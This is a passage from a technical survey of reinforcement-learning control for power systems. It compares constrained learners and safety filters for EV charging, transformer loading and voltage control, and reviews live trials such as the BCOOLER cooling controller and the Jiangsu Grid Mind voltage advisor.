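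Round-Robin overloaded at least one transformer on 77 of the 100 days. The five TC-CPL controllers overloaded a transformer in two quarter-hours over a combined 500 days, by 3.2 kW at worst. The reported averages and standard deviations imply that both overloads came from the same training run, so the other four controllers had none. For each of those four, however, 100 days without an overload are still consistent with a true rate as high as about one overloaded day in 34, at the 95 percent confidence level.

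The drop in overload is small in absolute terms because the district had little overload to begin with. Immediate charging, which ignores the transformers, delivered almost 12,000 kWh a day and overloaded them by only 4 kWh. The better tracking and service probably matter more to this operator than removing the last few kWh of overload.

### The single transformer, where tracking got worse

The 20-port site is a harder test of the transformer limit. Round-Robin overloaded the site's 42 kW transformer on about half the days, once by 19 kW. TC-CPL cut the overload from 1.86 to 0.0014 kWh a day and raised satisfaction from 0.974 to 0.985 while delivering about the same energy.

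But TC-CPL's tracking error was 22 percent higher than Round-Robin's, and that percentage understates the difference. The operator had bought far more energy than the cars could use, so even the schedule with perfect knowledge missed the profile by 94 kWh a day. Round-Robin's daily error was about 6 kWh above that minimum, and TC-CPL's was 28 kWh above it.

The high price of overload may be part of the reason. In the shorter runs, the price ended at about 54. At that price, one kWh of overload lowers the learner's reward as much as missing the charging target by 5 kW in every interval for 20 days. This creates a strong incentive to stay well below the limit and little incentive to follow the profile closely. In the same set of runs, TC-CPL tracked the profile better with the overload price frozen at 10.

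### Learners that had no price on overload

DDPG and PPO received a reward only for tracking. At the 20-port site, DDPG overloaded the transformer by 5.58 kWh a day, the most of any learner and slightly more than immediate charging, and overloads occurred on 68 percent of days. DDPG still earned the highest return of any learner there, because the return counts only tracking.

In the district, both learners overloaded transformers on more than half of the days and still undercharged the cars. Their tracking errors were more than twice Round-Robin's, even though tracking was their only goal.

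This isn't a fair test of DDPG and PPO as algorithms, because the researchers didn't tune them or give them the transformer limits or the household load. The limits weren't in their reward either, so they could hardly have avoided overloading a transformer.

### Constrained policy optimisation

CPO had the transformer data and a constraint on overload. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, designed it to keep the policy close to its limits throughout training, whereas a multiplier may take many updates to reach the right level. Each update solves a small optimisation problem:

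$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[A(s,a)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad G(\pi_k) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[A_G(s,a)]}{1-\gamma} \le d, \qquad D(\pi, \pi_k) \le \delta.$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the current policy, and $A$ estimates how much better an action is than that policy's usual choice. $G$ is the expected cost, $A_G$ estimates how much an action adds to it, and $d$ is the limit. The last condition keeps the new policy within a small distance $\delta$ of the old one, where the estimates are reliable. If no policy within that distance is predicted to meet the limit, the algorithm takes a *recovery step*, which lowers the cost regardless of the reward.

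Achiam and colleagues prove that an update from a policy within the limit can exceed it by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest amount, in any state, by which the new policy's action is expected to change the cost. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the excess can be 1,400 times $\epsilon$, so the guarantee is very loose. The measured results were much better. On simulated robots, CPO kept costs close to the limit, while a method with an ordinary multiplier often overshot or undershot. However, Stooke and colleagues cite a later comparison in which simple multiplier methods did as well as CPO or better.

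In the district, CPO avoided nearly all transformer overload by charging cars very little. It delivered 1,269 kWh a day, compared with 11,510 for TC-CPL, and 94 percent of cars left with less than 95 percent of their expected charge. Per unit of energy delivered, CPO still overloaded transformers about 20 times as much as TC-CPL.

The reason is that all 123 updates in each district run were recovery steps, which aimed to reduce overload and not to improve tracking. The overload limit was exactly zero, and no satisfaction constraint required CPO to charge the cars. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues attribute the poor service to this configuration and not to CPO. A fairer test would allow a little overload and add a satisfaction constraint.

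### Can an engineer set the prices by hand?

The usual objection to fixed penalties is that small changes in them can have large effects. In one robot task tested by Achiam and colleagues, a penalty of 1 produced a policy with massive safety violations, and a penalty of 5 produced one that never learned to earn any reward.

In the district, though, the fixed prices of 100 and 50 did as well as the self-tuning ones, with no statistically clear difference on any measure. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues hadn't tuned these prices either. At the 20-port site, the same prices led to similar overload but lower satisfaction than self-tuning (0.975 compared with 0.985).

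They then tried other pairs at that site, in runs a fifth as long:

| Overload price | Satisfaction price | Overload (kWh/day) | Tracking error (kWh/day) | Satisfaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-tuning | Self-tuning | 0.003 | 123.6 | 0.970 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.011 | 116.9 | 0.978 |
| 10 | 50 | 1.051 | 116.5 | 0.974 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.010 | 127.2 | 0.955 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.000 | 133.3 | 0.948 |
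| 2,000 | 50 | 0.000 | 146.6 | 0.922 |

Freezing the prices at their starting values, 10 for overload and 5 for satisfaction, gave better tracking and service than letting them adapt, and the difference in overload wasn't statistically clear. Raising only the satisfaction price to 50 was a serious mistake, because the learner then overloaded the transformer to charge more cars. At the starting prices, a gain of one percentage point in mean satisfaction offset 1.1 kWh of overload in the learner's objective. With the satisfaction price at 50, the same gain offset 11 kWh.

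Self-tuning is therefore mostly a convenience. One setting worked at both sites, while finding a good fixed pair requires a search at each. A full training run took about 16 hours for the 20-port site and 23 hours for the district, so a company with a few sites could easily run the search. Self-tuning looks much more attractive for a company with thousands of different sites.

### What a price does not guarantee

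A multiplier controls the average overload, so a controller that overloads a transformer by 20 kWh on one day in ten and none on the others meets a limit of 2 kWh a day. *Saute RL* reports similarly uneven costs in a task where a simulated car had to avoid hazards. A method using the update of Stooke and colleagues had an average safety cost of 13.7 per episode, but the worst tenth of episodes had costs of at least 48 and the worst hundredth at least 83.

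In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Dynamic Optimal Power Flow Control*, Wu, Scaglione and Arnold (2023) make this criticism of earlier constrained methods, because power-flow limits have to hold at every time step. Even with a limit of zero, which in theory allows no overload, TC-CPL didn't prevent the district's two overloaded quarter-hours. Enforcing the limit in every interval requires a separate layer that corrects the commands.

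Using a single price also fails to account for differences between transformers. TC-CPL adds up the overload on all 122 transformers and applies one price to the total. One kWh of overload in a quarter of an hour means an extra 4 kW, which is about 4 percent of the smallest transformer's limit and half a percent of the largest's, but the price is the same for both.

Zhang and colleagues instead train a network that sets a separate price for each state. These prices oscillate even more than a single price does, because raising the price in a dangerous state also raises it in similar but safe ones. They reduce the oscillation by adding a penalty on the square of the violation, which acts immediately, and by training the network towards a calculated target price. On eight simulated robot tasks, their method balanced reward and safety best overall among the methods they compared. They didn't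 test it on a power grid.

#### Training is unsafe

The price takes effect only after violations have happened. In the first batch of training days, TC-CPL overloaded transformers at both sites, and at the 20-port site it overloaded them more than Round-Robin did. Starting from Round-Robin's commands didn't prevent this, because the learner makes large random changes to them early on.

The usual convergence proofs for multiplier methods don't rule out violations during training. Stooke and colleagues note that these proofs require the price to change more slowly than the policy, so the learner may go through many policies that break the limit before the price is high enough. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues conclude that training should be done in a simulator. Training also requires each car's battery level at departure, which a real operator usually can't measure.

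#### A target that can't be met

If no available policy can meet the target, the price keeps rising until it reaches its cap. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues produced this problem by setting $\rho$ to 0.25, so that the learner could change Round-Robin's commands by at most a quarter of full power. When Round-Robin's command was full power, the learner could lower it only to 75 percent. Overload in the district never fell below 2.4 kWh a day in any batch of training days. The integral therefore grows by at least 4.8 per update, which would raise the price from 10 to 500 in about 100 updates.

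Once the price reaches the cap, it acts as a fixed penalty. The limit is still broken, and a very high price can outweigh the other goals. A price that keeps rising is a warning that the target may be impossible, but slow learning can also cause this. At the 20-port site, the price was still rising slowly at the end of the main runs, even though the target was attainable.

An engineer can limit this problem by checking before training that the targets can be met together. For each test day, Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues confirmed that a schedule computed with perfect knowledge could avoid all overload and reach 95 percent satisfaction. They couldn't prove that a controller without that knowledge can do both.

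### Two other designs from 2026

Two other recent controllers for groups of charging stations have to keep the network's voltage within its limits, but neither limits transformer overload.

*Safe Decentralized Operation of EV Virtual Power Plant with Limited Network Visibility* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives each of four ten-charger stations its own agent, which receives the voltages and loads only at nearby connection points. A critic with information from all the stations helps train the agents, as in the MAPPO method for transmission grids. The multiplier uses the integral-only rule.

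Over 100 test days, the new method's average voltage violation was about 46 percent lower than that of a multi-agent version of TD3, but only 31 percent lower than that of ordinary MAPPO. MAPPO is the better comparison because the new method builds on it. But the new method also adds a network that processes recent measurements, so the multiplier may not account for all of the improvement. The same multiplier covers both voltage violations and undercharged cars, so the learner can offset more of one with less of the other.

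Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boundary for Spatio-Temporal Vehicle-to-Grid Scheduling*, rely on calculation instead of prices. A SAC network chooses generator outputs and some of the voltages, and a solver works out the remaining quantities so that supply matches demand. Below it, a simple formula sets the least power that each car must receive in the current hour:

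$$P_{\min} = \max(0,\ E - nP_{\max}),$$

where $E$ is the energy the car still needs, $n$ the number of hours left after this one, and $P_{\max}$ its maximum charging power. A car that needs 40 kWh and has three hours left after this one, at up to 11 kW, must receive at least 7 kWh now.

In simulations, the method gave every car the energy it needed, compared with 66 to 92 percent of cars under CPO and three other constrained learners. Costs were 7 to 13 percent higher than with MPC, but the method ran much faster. The paper's text gives speed-ups of 52 to 319 times, though its reported runtimes imply about 300 to 1,000 times.

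The guarantee for drivers depends on knowing when each car will leave, but the operator in the TC-CPL study doesn't know this. It also requires that the grid can supply every car's minimum charging power at once. The simulation made this fairly easy, since every car stayed for eight hours and needed only about three hours of charging. The grid constraints held less well on the largest network, which had 141 connection points. The biggest mismatch in its power-balance equations was 0.41 in the study's units, compared with 0.002 or less on the two smaller networks and zero for MPC.

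## Correcting unsafe commands before they reach the equipment

The district controllers in the previous section still overloaded a transformer on rare occasions, even after training with a penalty for overloads. A *safety filter* can prevent this by checking each command just before it reaches the equipment and changing any that would break a limit.

In *SAVER*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2021) built a filter of this kind for voltage control. They trained a DDPG controller to set the reactive power of inverters on a simulated 12 kV feeder with 13 buses. The controller receives the voltage and active power at every bus and chooses new settings every six seconds. Its training objective favors voltages near normal and low use of reactive power, but does not force the voltages to stay within 5 percent of normal (11.4 to 12.6 kV).

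### The smallest change that keeps voltages within limits

The filter takes the settings $\pi(s)$ that the controller proposes and finds the closest settings $q$ that keep every predicted voltage within its limits:

$$\min_q\ \tfrac12\lVert q-\pi(s)\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \underline v \le v_0 + Rp + Xq \le \bar v.$$

Here $v_0$ is the voltage at the start of the feeder and $p$ is the active power at each bus. The matrices $R$ and $X$ describe how strongly the voltages respond to active and reactive power. If the proposal already meets the limits, it passes through unchanged.

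Suppose the proposal would leave the last bus on a line 6 percent above normal voltage, one percentage point above the limit. One unit of reactive power at that bus shifts its voltage by 0.97 points, while one unit at a bus nearer the substation shifts it by only 0.16. The smallest correction that removes the excess lowers the two reactive power settings by 1.00 and 0.17 units, in proportion to their effects. A simple formula gives this answer when only one voltage is at its limit. On a feeder, several voltages usually are, so Chen and colleagues use a standard quadratic programming solver.

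They tested the controller with and without the filter, and compared both with a simple linear rule, on 14,420 samples. The filter uses a linear model of the feeder, but they computed the resulting voltages with the full power-flow equations.

| Controller | Voltage outside limits | Average reactive power | Computing time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear rule | 9.96% | 1.968 kVAR | 9.0 ms |
| Learned, no filter | 10.82% | 1.543 kVAR | 8.9 ms |
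| Learned, with filter | 0.01% | 1.829 kVAR | 19.2 ms |

The filtered controller used 19 percent more reactive power than the unfiltered one, which used less partly because it left more than half of the buses above the limit around noon. The filtered controller still used 7 percent less than the linear rule. The extra 10 milliseconds hardly matter when each step lasts six seconds.

In Chen and colleagues' table, the filtered controller keeps voltages safe in all but one or two samples (0.01 percent), which doesn't quite support their conclusion that it always does. They suggest that the linear model was inaccurate for those samples, or that the inverters couldn't correct the voltage with reactive power alone. The test's 14,420 samples, taken every six seconds, cover only about one day, so they are weak evidence of how the controller would perform on unusual days.

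Keeping voltages within limits doesn't ensure closed-loop stability either. A voltage that alternates between 4 percent above and 4 percent below normal at every step stays within a 5 percent limit. Slope limits built into the neural network can rule out that kind of oscillation, so a voltage controller may need both kinds of limit.

### The same idea for a transformer

For a single transformer, the filter doesn't need a solver. Suppose a 100 kW transformer carries 60 kW of other load, leaving 40 kW for charging, and the controller commands 55 kW. The filter can multiply every command by 40/55, or about 0.73, to bring the total down to 40 kW. A car that would have charged at 11 kW then charges at 8 kW.

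In general, the factor is

$$\min(1,\ H/U),$$

where $H$ is the headroom and $U$ is the most power that the commands could draw. Cars may draw less than their commands allow but never more, so the filter doesn't need to know how much each car will accept. This makes it somewhat too cautious. If several cars are nearly full and the 55 kW of commands would have drawn only 38 kW, the filter still scales every command down.

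Scaling changes the commands more than necessary by SAVER's measure. If two cars have commands of 11 and 4 kW and the headroom is 10 kW, scaling gives them 7.3 and 2.7 kW. The smallest change would take 2.5 kW from each, leaving 8.5 and 1.5 kW. Neither method gives priority to the car that leaves first, because the filter has no departure times.

Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues tested this correction at the 20-port site on Round-Robin and on TC-CPL controllers that had trained for a fifth of the usual number of steps. Overload fell to zero for both. The correction reduced the delivered energy by 0.035 percent for TC-CPL and 1.9 percent for Round-Robin. The Round-Robin loss was about 2.3 kWh a day, not much more than the 1.9 kWh a day by which Round-Robin had been overloading the transformer.

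### Where the safety comes from

A simple rule with the filter also had no overload, so the protection comes from the filter, not from learning. Training with a penalty for overload only reduces how much the filter has to cut.

A learned controller is therefore worth using only if it provides better tracking and service. At this site, filtered Round-Robin follows the purchased profile more closely than TC-CPL but serves drivers slightly worse. An operator who cares most about the profile would do better with filtered Round-Robin.

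Learning looks more useful on the 600-port district, where Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues didn't test the filter. Round-Robin's overload there was only about 0.04 percent of the energy it delivered. A filter would probably change Round-Robin's other results very little, so TC-CPL should keep its 27 percent lower tracking error.

A filter also makes a controller easier to check. An engineer can verify one formula instead of a whole neural network, and the result still holds after the operator retrains the network.

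### Filters that look further ahead

SAVER and the headroom correction consider only a command's effect in the current interval. That is enough if the current command doesn't affect which commands will be safe later. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that other systems can satisfy every limit now even though a later violation has become unavoidable. A filter for such a system has to keep it inside a set of states from which it can always stay safe. The main methods differ in how they find or represent that set.

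A *shield* blocks the unsafe actions in a fixed list. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a model to compute the risk of every action in every state and hides the actions whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold. Its examples are small grid worlds in which an agent must avoid lava or an adversary. The model must have a manageable number of states, so the method can't handle the ten-charger example, which has $10^{20}$ states, unless an engineer drastically simplifies it.

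*Reachability analysis* starts with the states that break a limit and works backwards to find every state from which a violation is unavoidable. The remaining states form the largest possible safe set. The computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) put the practical limit for the exact method at about six variables.

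A *control barrier function* $b$ measures how much safety margin remains, and it is never negative in a safe state. In a simple version, the filter allows only commands that satisfy

$$b(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,b(x_k),$$

where $x_k$ is the state at step $k$ and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a transformer is 20 °C below its temperature limit and $\alpha$ is 0.2. After the next interval it must still be at least 16 °C below the limit, and after the one that follows, at least 12.8 °C. The site can use the transformer's capacity to absorb heat, but the temperature has to approach the limit more and more slowly.

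The method requires a function for which there is always a command that satisfies the condition, and such functions are hard to find for nonlinear systems. The temperature margin would not meet this requirement if household load alone could overheat the transformer.

Su and colleagues list barrier functions among the methods that encourage safety without guaranteeing it. They seem to mean penalties used in training that grow as the system nears a limit, rather than the similarly named methods that check commands during operation.

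A *predictive safety filter* avoids computing the whole safe set. Like MPC, it makes a plan at every step:

1. Measure the current state and take the controller's proposed command.
2. Search for a plan that meets every limit and ends in a state where a simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. Among such plans, choose the one whose first command is closest to the proposal.
3. Carry out that first command, then start again at the next step.

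A safety filter that plans ahead needs a model of how the system changes over time, enough computing power to solve the planning problem at every step, and a safe end state. If the filter fails to find a new plan at some step, it can follow the rest of its last one. *Safety-Aware Dimension Selection for Reduced-Order Model Predictive Control* (2026) proves that this stored plan still leads to the safe end state if the model is exact and nothing disturbs the system.

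A filter that switches to a *backup controller* uses a simulation instead of a search. It simulates the proposed command followed by the backup controller, which is a fixed rule. If the simulated system stays safe, the command goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over immediately. *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (2025) describes a related method that uses the backup controller only in predictions and never runs it. The predictions show whether the system could still get to safety after a command, which lets the filter allow more commands.

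A safe backup is easier to find for some tasks than for others. Stopping all charging keeps a transformer within its limit as long as the other load fits under that limit. Voltage control has no equally simple backup, because setting every inverter's reactive power to zero may leave the voltage too high on a sunny day with little load. On a transmission grid, doing nothing is unsafe when a line is overloaded, because it lets the line disconnect.

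### When the model or the measurements are wrong

A filter's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its inputs. In the 100 kW example, if the input for the other load is 60 kW but the actual load is 66 kW, the filter still allows 40 kW of charging and the transformer carries 106 kW.

Engineers usually tighten the limit by the largest error they expect. Keeping the total 6 percent below the rating would cover this error, but the cars would lose 6 kW whenever the limit applied. Schoellig and colleagues describe barrier functions and predictive filters that include such a margin, sized either for the worst possible error or to hold with a chosen probability. Chen and colleagues leave this step to future work, so SAVER has no protection against wrong line data.

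When Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues tested TC-CPL without the filter and gave it the household load from 15 minutes earlier, it overloaded the 42 kW transformer on 6 percent of days, by up to 3.4 kW, or about 8 percent of the transformer's rating. As a rough estimate, a charging site whose filter used equally old readings might need a margin at least that large.

The headroom correction is less vulnerable to errors in the data from individual ports. The unfiltered controller overloaded the transformer on 23 percent of days, by up to 7.2 kW, when it received this data 15 minutes late. The correction uses only the commands and the headroom, so it would have prevented these overloads if the load reading had been accurate.

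Some filters don't fully enforce the limit even according to their own models. Wang, Nimalsiri and colleagues (2026), in *HetGPS*, tested a voltage filter for 200 to 3,218 cars on a model of an Australian network. The filter reduced the share of hourly voltage readings outside the limits from between 3.9 and 7.7 percent, depending on the network, to between 0.5 and 3.4 percent. Several design choices explain why violations remain:

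- The filter may change each command by at most 20 to 35 percent of full power, depending on the predicted risk.
- It stops after ten rounds of corrections, even if some predicted voltages are still outside the limits.
- A later rule, which makes sure that cars leave with enough charge, can reverse a correction.

The linear network model also overstates how strongly charging affects voltage, so a correction may look sufficient when it isn't. Wang and colleagues say a certified version would need a validated margin for model error.

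The HetGPS filter's benefit is hard to judge because the paper's results without it conflict. In a separate comparison of learning methods on the same five networks, also without the filter, the same kind of controller had violation rates below 0.06 percent.

In *Make Safe Decisions in Power System*, Bi, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use a learned model inside the filter. Their controller decides how many customers to disconnect after a fault so that the voltage doesn't collapse. A second neural network estimates how far the grid would then be from instability. If that margin is too small, the filter keeps changing the proposed disconnections in the direction that raises the estimate until it is safe. Bi and colleagues tested the method on the 39-bus New England model and on a model of the Guangdong provincial grid in China.

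This avoids the need for precise grid data, and Bi and colleagues provide a proof of security. However, the filter relies on the estimated margin, so it can allow a disconnection that is too small if the estimate is wrong in an unusual situation.

### When no safe command exists

If households alone draw 105 kW from the 100 kW transformer, no charging command can prevent the overload. The headroom correction sensibly stops all charging, which still leaves 5 kW of overload. A filter that relies on a solver, such as SAVER's, handles this case less well because the solver can't return a command when none meets the limit.

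The standard remedy is a *slack variable* $\varepsilon \ge 0$, which lets the plan exceed a limit by $\varepsilon$ with a penalty of $\lambda_1\varepsilon + \lambda_2\varepsilon^2$. The solver then always finds an answer and keeps the violation small.

The linear part of this penalty can prevent avoidable overloads. Suppose the filter needs to cut 55 kW of commands by 15 kW, and it minimizes the square of the cut plus a penalty on the remaining overload $\varepsilon$, with both measured in kW. With only a quadratic penalty of $10\varepsilon^2$, it cuts 13.6 kW and leaves 1.4 kW of overload, although a full cut was possible. With a linear penalty of $30\varepsilon$ or more, it cuts the full 15 kW. Schoellig and colleagues note that, for convex problems like this one, a large enough linear penalty makes the filter exceed a limit only when it has no alternative.

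A slack variable can't remove the remaining violation, so the site still needs a fuse or another protective device. The operator should also get an alarm whenever the slack is above zero.

### Filters that lead into a dead end

A filter that checks only one step at a time can approve a series of commands that eventually leaves no acceptable command. Suppose several cars need a total of 80 kWh within two hours, and the transformer has 40 kW of headroom throughout. The controller charges at only 20 kW in the first hour, and the headroom correction allows it. The cars then need 60 kW in the second hour, so either the transformer exceeds its limit or drivers leave without enough charge.

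The headroom correction would still protect the transformer, because it can always cut the charging, but drivers would leave with less charge than they need. Preventing that requires a forward-looking rule, such as the minimum-power formula of Yan and colleagues in the previous section, which depends on knowing departure times.

Checking actions one step ahead may not protect the equipment on a transmission grid. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* uses a shield that simulates each proposed action for one step and replaces it with doing nothing if any line would exceed 98 percent of its capacity. On a 14-bus grid with one line forced out of service, PPO lasted about 50 of 200 steps without the shield and 158 with it. However, the shield rejected about 24 actions per episode, and peak line loading still averaged 114 percent of capacity.

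The shield couldn't guarantee safety because its fallback was to do nothing, which doesn't relieve a line that is already overloaded. The controller's only other actions were to disconnect single lines, which often increases the load on the rest. Adding a higher-level policy to choose the overall plan let the controller survive all 200 steps, with a peak loading of 85 percent and almost no rejections.

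These numbers warrant some caution because the paper still contains a drafting note about replacing its figures. On a larger grid, the plain policy also did about as well as the full system, with a peak loading of 88 percent compared with 87 percent for the full system.

Oh and colleagues provide better evidence for checking further ahead. They trained a simulated robot car to reach a goal, or to drive fast around a circle, without hitting walls or pillars. One of their filters simulated each proposed move followed by a learned backup policy, and allowed the move only if the backup could bring the car safely to a stop. This filter had no violations in five training runs on each task. Another filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of whether a state was safe, had some violations, though fewer than the learners without a filter.

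The car is safe once it has stopped. A charging site is similarly safe when all charging is off, as long as the other load fits under the limit. A transmission grid has no such safe state, so a predictive filter there would need a carefully designed backup plan.

### Learners that lean on the filter

A controller trained without a filter may keep proposing unsafe commands after a filter is added. The filter then overrides it repeatedly, and the system can switch back and forth between the controller's proposals and the filter's corrections, which Oh and colleagues call chattering.

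They solve this by training with the same filter that will run in operation. They prove that this does not reduce long-run performance if the filter is perfect, meaning that it blocks every command that could lead to a violation and changes no others. With such a filter, every proposal results in a safe command, and every safe command remains available. The learner is therefore solving an ordinary MDP in which the possible policies are exactly the safe ones, so the best policy in that MDP is also the best safe policy. Training is safe too, which it isn't when the learner is only penalized for violations.

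Real filters aren't perfect in this sense. The headroom correction sometimes cuts commands that wouldn't have caused an overload, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to it. In the robot tests, though, learners with imperfect filters still earned at least as much reward as unfiltered ones.

The training data also have to match what happened. If the controller proposed 55 kW and the cars received 40 kW, a critic that treats 55 kW as the executed command learns to associate it with the results of 40 kW. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends training the critic on the executed command. Oh and colleagues instead treat the filter as part of the environment, so the critic learns what happens when the controller proposes 55 kW and the filter corrects it. This works as long as the filter never changes.

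Training with a filter makes the learner depend on it. With 40 kW of headroom, proposals of 55 and 70 kW that divide the power in the same way produce the same charging and reward, so training does not favor the smaller one. If the filter later failed, the transformer could receive the full 70 kW.

Penalizing overload during training gives some protection against this, if the operator applies the penalty to the proposed commands rather than the corrected ones. TC-CPL was trained with an overload penalty and no filter, so it learned to avoid overload itself. If the filter at the 20-port site stopped working, TC-CPL would overload the transformer far less than Round-Robin.

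## From the simulator to working equipment

The voltage filter and the 600-port charging controller ran only in simulation, where mistakes can't damage equipment. Live deployments of RL on physical equipment are much rarer, and one of the best documented involves cooling. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) describes how Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind and the building-management company Trane used a learned controller to run the cooling plants at two sites.

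### Two cooling plants

One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. These plants chill water with large refrigeration machines called chillers and pump it through the buildings, while cooling towers release the heat outdoors. Every five minutes the learned controller, BCOOLER, chose settings such as water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps to run. Its reward was the negative of the energy the plant used.

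BCOOLER chose the settings as follows:

1. Generate up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy 59 constraints on the settings themselves.
2. Use ten neural networks to predict the plant's energy use over the next 15 minutes, along with the measurements that 24 further constraints apply to.
3. Discard any combination that would break one of those 24 constraints according to the predictions, with a wider margin where the ten networks disagree.
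4. Choose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a penalty for disagreement. In 5 percent of steps, try a promising combination that the networks are less sure about.

The networks learned from what the plant recorded in the 15 minutes after each decision, never from their own estimates, so the deadly triad couldn't make those estimates diverge. Because BCOOLER looks only 15 minutes ahead, it also resembles MPC with a learned model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* accepts it as RL, but doesn't accept Google's earlier data-centre cooling system without a public primary source showing that it was more than predictive control. That distinction is hard to draw, since Luo and colleagues describe the two cooling algorithms as similar.

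Each trial lasted three months. BCOOLER and Trane's existing rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days. The researchers compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads, and excluded the first two hours after each switch. BCOOLER used about 9 percent less energy at the university and 13 percent less at the mixed-use complex, and it violated the 24 measured constraints about as often as the existing controller did.

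Trane had tuned its rules before the trial, so the saving over an ordinary plant might be larger. But BCOOLER saved less in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment runs near full capacity and there is little left to optimise. The trials took place between the hot and cold seasons, so the saving over a whole summer might be smaller.

### Who was in control, and what went wrong

An operator had to enable BCOOLER, but it then ran without anyone approving each command. The building's management system checked every command and could change it. Control returned automatically to the old rules if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce a command. Staff on either side could also switch it off at any time, and Trane then had to switch it back on by hand.

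The early networks did not use the controller's actions in their predictions. The old rules always responded to the same conditions in the same way, so the plant's records held almost no information about what other settings would have done. The networks could predict energy use quite accurately from the weather and the load alone, so an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't have revealed that they were useless for choosing settings.

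The team found the problem by testing the networks against a few dozen relationships that engineers already knew. For example, switching from two chillers to one at low load should lower the predicted energy use. To fix the problem, they cut the inputs from 176 available measurements to 50 and trained only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although they had about ten times as much data from the old controller.

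The constraints also caused trouble, because facility managers had never had to write down every limit in mathematical form and some of their limits conflicted. Sometimes no combination of settings satisfied all of them, and the old controller had to take over. The team used a hand-written rule instead of the networks to choose how many chillers to run, because chillers shouldn't switch on or off more than once every two hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

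Sensors drifted too, and BCOOLER learned to compensate. In one case a chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the main one, so a setting of 45°F produced water at 43°F. BCOOLER set the chiller to 47°F to produce water at 45°F, the maximum allowed. This saves energy, but only works safely while the thermometer's error stays the same. If a technician recalibrated the thermometer, the same setting would produce water 2°F above the limit. The problem might persist for some time because, although BCOOLER retrained every day, each day added only about 300 examples, and most of the training data would still reflect the old error.

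Luo and colleagues concluded that no off-the-shelf RL algorithm would have worked, and that RL would have to require much less engineering per building before it could be widely used. Four years later, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* still describes the evidence as two live experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

### Why a cooling plant forgives mistakes

Suppose a controller starts giving bad commands and an operator needs ten minutes to notice and switch it off. A cooling controller will have sent two commands by then. If the building warms by 2 °C an hour without cooling, it will be a third of a degree warmer, and few people inside will have noticed.

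Inverters that correct the voltage every six seconds act 100 times in those ten minutes. In the earlier example with overly steep controllers, a 1 percent deviation passed the 5 percent limit at the third step, which would be after 18 seconds. Buildings and water pipes store heat, so the temperature changes slowly whatever the controller does, but voltage has no such buffer.

*Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025) describes three levels of voltage control: regulators on individual generators respond within seconds, regional controllers within minutes, and a network-wide optimisation within 15 minutes to several hours. If a learned controller works at one of the slower levels, there is time for checks between commands. But a bad command still changes the voltage within seconds, and the voltage may stay wrong until the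 next command.

Charging lies somewhere between building temperature control and fast voltage control. A transformer heats up slowly, so a mild overload gives an operator time to step in, as a warming building does. That makes transformer loading a better candidate for live trials than fast voltage control, as long as other equipment controls the voltage and a fuse or relay protects against severe overloads.

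### Learned voltage control in Chinese control rooms

The best-known deployment in a power system is in Jiangsu province, China, where the state-owned grid company installed software often called Grid Mind in a control centre in November 2019. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) reports the software's results for the city of Zhangjiagang, which has 45 substations and about 100 high-voltage lines. Every five minutes, a SAC controller received a snapshot of the live grid and chose voltage settings for 12 generators in five power plants. It had to keep voltages within limits, avoid overloading lines and reduce the energy lost in transmission.

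Over six weeks, from December 2019 to January 2020, the software processed 7,249 snapshots and gave valid commands for 99.41 percent of them. Voltages were outside their limits in 1,019 snapshots. The controller's commands eliminated the violations in 1,014 of these and reduced them in the other five. Transmission losses fell by an average of 3.6 percent.

The control centre's power-flow program calculated these results by simulating each command's effect on the recorded snapshot. Diao and colleagues don't report that anyone sent the commands to the generators. They say a project to let a learned controller directly switch voltage equipment in one small zone is still under way. The Jiangsu system in this study is therefore best classed as advisory. An earlier paper on the same approach, *Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-Based Autonomous Voltage Control for Power Grid Operations*, also presents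 its commands as support for grid operators, despite the word "autonomous" in the title.

The difference matters even with a success rate above 99 percent, because the remaining 0.59 percent is about 43 snapshots, or one a day. An operator can ignore one invalid suggestion a day, but a controller that acts alone needs a reliable way to catch it. The snapshots also cover only about 60 percent of the five-minute intervals in those six weeks. If the others are missing because the grid data were incomplete or the power-flow program found no solution, the test may have left out some of the hardest moments.

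The 2025 paper describes later work in a provincial control centre in East China. In one test, the controller trained on about 6,000 snapshots and then fixed every voltage violation in roughly 3,000 others, in at most two rounds of commands. In another, it adjusted generators to keep five important transmission corridors below 90 percent of their limits. The control centre's existing automatic systems kept running throughout. The design also calls for a power-flow program to check each learned command before use.

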